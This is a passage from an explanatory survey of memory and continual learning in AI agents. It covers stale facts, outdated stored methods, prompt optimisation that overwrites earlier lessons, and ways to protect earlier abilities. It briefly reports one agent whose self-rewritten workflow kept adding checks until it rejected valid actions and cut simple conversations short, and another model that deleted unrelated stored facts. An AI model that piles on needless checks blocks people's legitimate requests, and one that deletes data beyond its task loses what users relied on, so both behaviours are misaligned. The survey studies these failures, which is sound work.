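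Outdated entries are difficult to find because a contradiction can look much like the original, as "The card limit is £40" and "The card limit is £60" do. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that contradictions have embeddings closer to the original fact than restatements of it do, so no similarity threshold can separate them. Its system stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value. When a new value arrives for the same subject and relation, the system retires the old one without calling a model. This works well for card limits and addresses, but a general lesson about handling complaints is much harder to label with a subject and relation.

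Correcting a fact may also leave behind conclusions that an agent drew from it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), agents answered 90.7% of questions correctly when the harness corrected the original fact but kept an outdated conclusion, and 99.6% when it removed the conclusion too. If the shop corrects its note on the payment system, it needs to find the refund procedure that depends on that note. A harness can find such entries only if it records which entries came from which.

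A model that can edit the memory freely may also delete facts it should keep. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a harness that retrieves the five closest stored facts whenever a new statement arrives and asks a model to keep, rewrite or delete each one. Only 1.3% of the final answers were outdated, but the model had also deleted facts about people or things the new statement didn't concern, and retrieval found no version of 13.3% of the facts. Archiving retired entries, as TEPA does, makes such mistakes reversible. Anthropic's dreaming job, which corrected a false landmark in *Pokémon Red*, had the original transcripts to check against.

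### Methods that no longer fit the task

A stored method can fail when a new task needs it in a slightly different form, even if its facts are still true. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a version of ALFWorld that worded some commands differently, giving them successful household trajectories from the *Memp* project. Qwen2.5-14B solved 72.4% of the tasks without retrieved memory and 20.1% with the trajectories. The larger Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.3% to 69.4%.

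Outdated commands, which made up 19 of 877 lines, caused almost all of the damage. When Li and colleagues replaced only those commands in a controlled test, the smaller model's success rate rose to 82.1%. Shortening the trajectories without changing the commands raised it only to 23.1%, so length was not the main problem.

The full system, MATE, also removes old instructions and lists each action with its conditions and effects. It scored 81.3% with the smaller model and 93.3% with the larger one, using about a tenth of the tokens. A bare list of corrected actions did almost as well, at 79.1% and 91.8%.

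MATE replaces commands from a fixed list, so it repairs only differences identified in advance. It helped little when the memory was already up to date. With newly collected ALFWorld trajectories, the smaller model scored 79.9% using the full trajectories and 76.9% using MATE's versions. Full trajectories also did better in travel planning, where the agent must track constraints across the whole trip. Selective Experience Use has a model compare retrieved material with the new task. This is more flexible, but the model can be wrong about what applies.

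### New lessons that displace old ones

An agent can also overwrite its text much as training overwrites weights. In prompt optimisation, a model repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions in response to feedback, while the agent's weights stay frozen. In *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA, a leading method of this kind, on tool use, then questions about company finances, then biology questions. They report that learning biology lowered GEPA's scores on the two earlier tasks by an average of 11.8 points, compared with 8.3 points for GRPO, which trains the weights by reinforcement learning. GRPO also improved more than GEPA on each new task.

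GEPA forgets because it accepts a new prompt if it improves results on the current task, without testing it on earlier tasks. Liu and colleagues' method, EFRE, keeps a small set of past examples for each prompt. A revised prompt must score nearly as well on these examples as the old one did. If it doesn't, EFRE tries to add the new lesson to another prompt, and creates a new prompt if no existing one can be revised successfully. For each new input, a model chooses which prompt to use. After the biology stage, EFRE's score on finance questions fell by 1.6 points, compared with 25.1 for GEPA. EFRE's final average over the three tasks was 7.5 points higher than GRPO's.

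Separate notes avoid this kind of overwriting, but if a harness limits their number, new notes replace old ones. Without a limit, an old note may rank so low in the search results as notes accumulate that the agent never sees it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls "functional forgetting".

Yu and colleagues looked for such losses in four kinds of agent. They let each kind adapt to new tasks and compared ordinary updates with updates that protected what had worked before, a method they call Capability-Preserving Evolution.

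- The first agent handled customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A model rewrote its workflow to cope with complex requests, and the protected version kept the aims and rules of the original workflow in view.
- The second had room for 30 skills and studied algebra, geometry and number theory in turn. Ordinary updates deleted the least-used skills. The protected version merged similar skills and kept the ones that had been most useful.
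- The third trained its weights on three medical subjects in turn, with a penalty in the protected version for changing weights that mattered to earlier subjects.
- The fourth kept a text of advice on mathematics and moved on to geometry after learning three other topics. The protected version avoided rewriting advice that had repeatedly worked.

The table shows scores on earlier tasks after the agent had adapted to the new ones.

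| What the agent changed | Earlier tasks | Ordinary updates (%) | Protected updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple customer requests | 41.8 | 52.8 |
| Skills (GPT-4o mini) | Algebra | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Weights (Llama 3.2 3B) | Anatomy | 68.9 | 70.3 |
| Advice (average of two models) | Three mathematical topics | 81.6 | 83.3 |

The workflow got worse because the model responded to each failure by adding another check. The checks helped with complex requests, but together they rejected valid actions and ended simple conversations early. Protection improved results on complex requests too, from 23.9% to 33.4%.

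Yu and colleagues conclude that all four kinds of agent lose earlier abilities. The experiment supports this, but most of the effects are small. The advice agent, whose weights never changed, fell from 83.9% to 81.6% under ordinary updates, and chance could explain part of the drop. The largest difference in the table is about eight simple requests out of 68. The figures for workflows, skills and weights compare two updated agents, so they measure how much protection helped, not how much either agent lost.

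### Weights and files compared

The causes of forgetting differ between the two routes, and so do the ways to repair it.

| | Experience in the weights | Experience in files |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Training can weaken any earlier ability, including ones that nobody tests | The model keeps its abilities, but stored items can mislead it, go out of date or stop appearing in searches |
| Cost | High when learning, with nothing extra to search or read later | Usually low when storing, with searching and reading in every task |
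| Inspection | Nobody can read what the model learned or trace it to an event | People can read each entry and, with good records, trace its source |
| Reversal | Usually requires restoring an older copy, which also removes everything learned since | A person can correct or delete one entry, though conclusions drawn from it may remain |

Files are clearly easier to inspect and reverse than changes to a model's weights. If an agent's notes make it perform worse, it can ignore them and immediately return to its baseline without memory. Training the weights works better when a lesson has to carry over to cases that no note describes. In *Continual-ARC*, for example, training helped a small model with new puzzle rules far more than saved programs did.

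Neither storing memory outside the weights nor updating the weights is clearly better at preventing forgetting. There was more forgetting with GEPA's prompt than with reinforcement learning, and less with EFRE than with either. The successful methods of both kinds protect earlier abilities in some way, such as by testing on old examples, limiting which weights can change, or using a target close to the model's existing behaviour.

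### Training a model to use its notes

An agent can also combine the two, storing changing details in files and the skill of using them in its weights. For example, in *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram gave models a fixed set of notes on a large body of documents, then trained them by reinforcement learning to answer questions using the notes and the original files. The reward was higher for correct answers and lower for searches that used more resources. The documents came from a fictional law firm, a fictional office-supplies business and Engram's own workspace.

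Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points over the same models using the same notes without training. It cost 5% to 30% as much as building the notes. One model still did better than its untrained version after edits to the notes totalling 23 million tokens, so it had learned general habits, such as when to check the original document, and not only the notes' contents. Such training addresses the problem of agents that retrieve the right note but fail to act on it. But the models only read notes that another agent had written, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would also help an agent record its own experience.

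Other combinations move well-tested lessons from files into the weights, as Pink and colleagues proposed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists open questions about such systems, including when to move a lesson and whether the file or the weights should prevail if they conflict. When the shop's payment system changes in June, someone can correct the refund note in a minute, but a model trained to split every refund may keep doing so.
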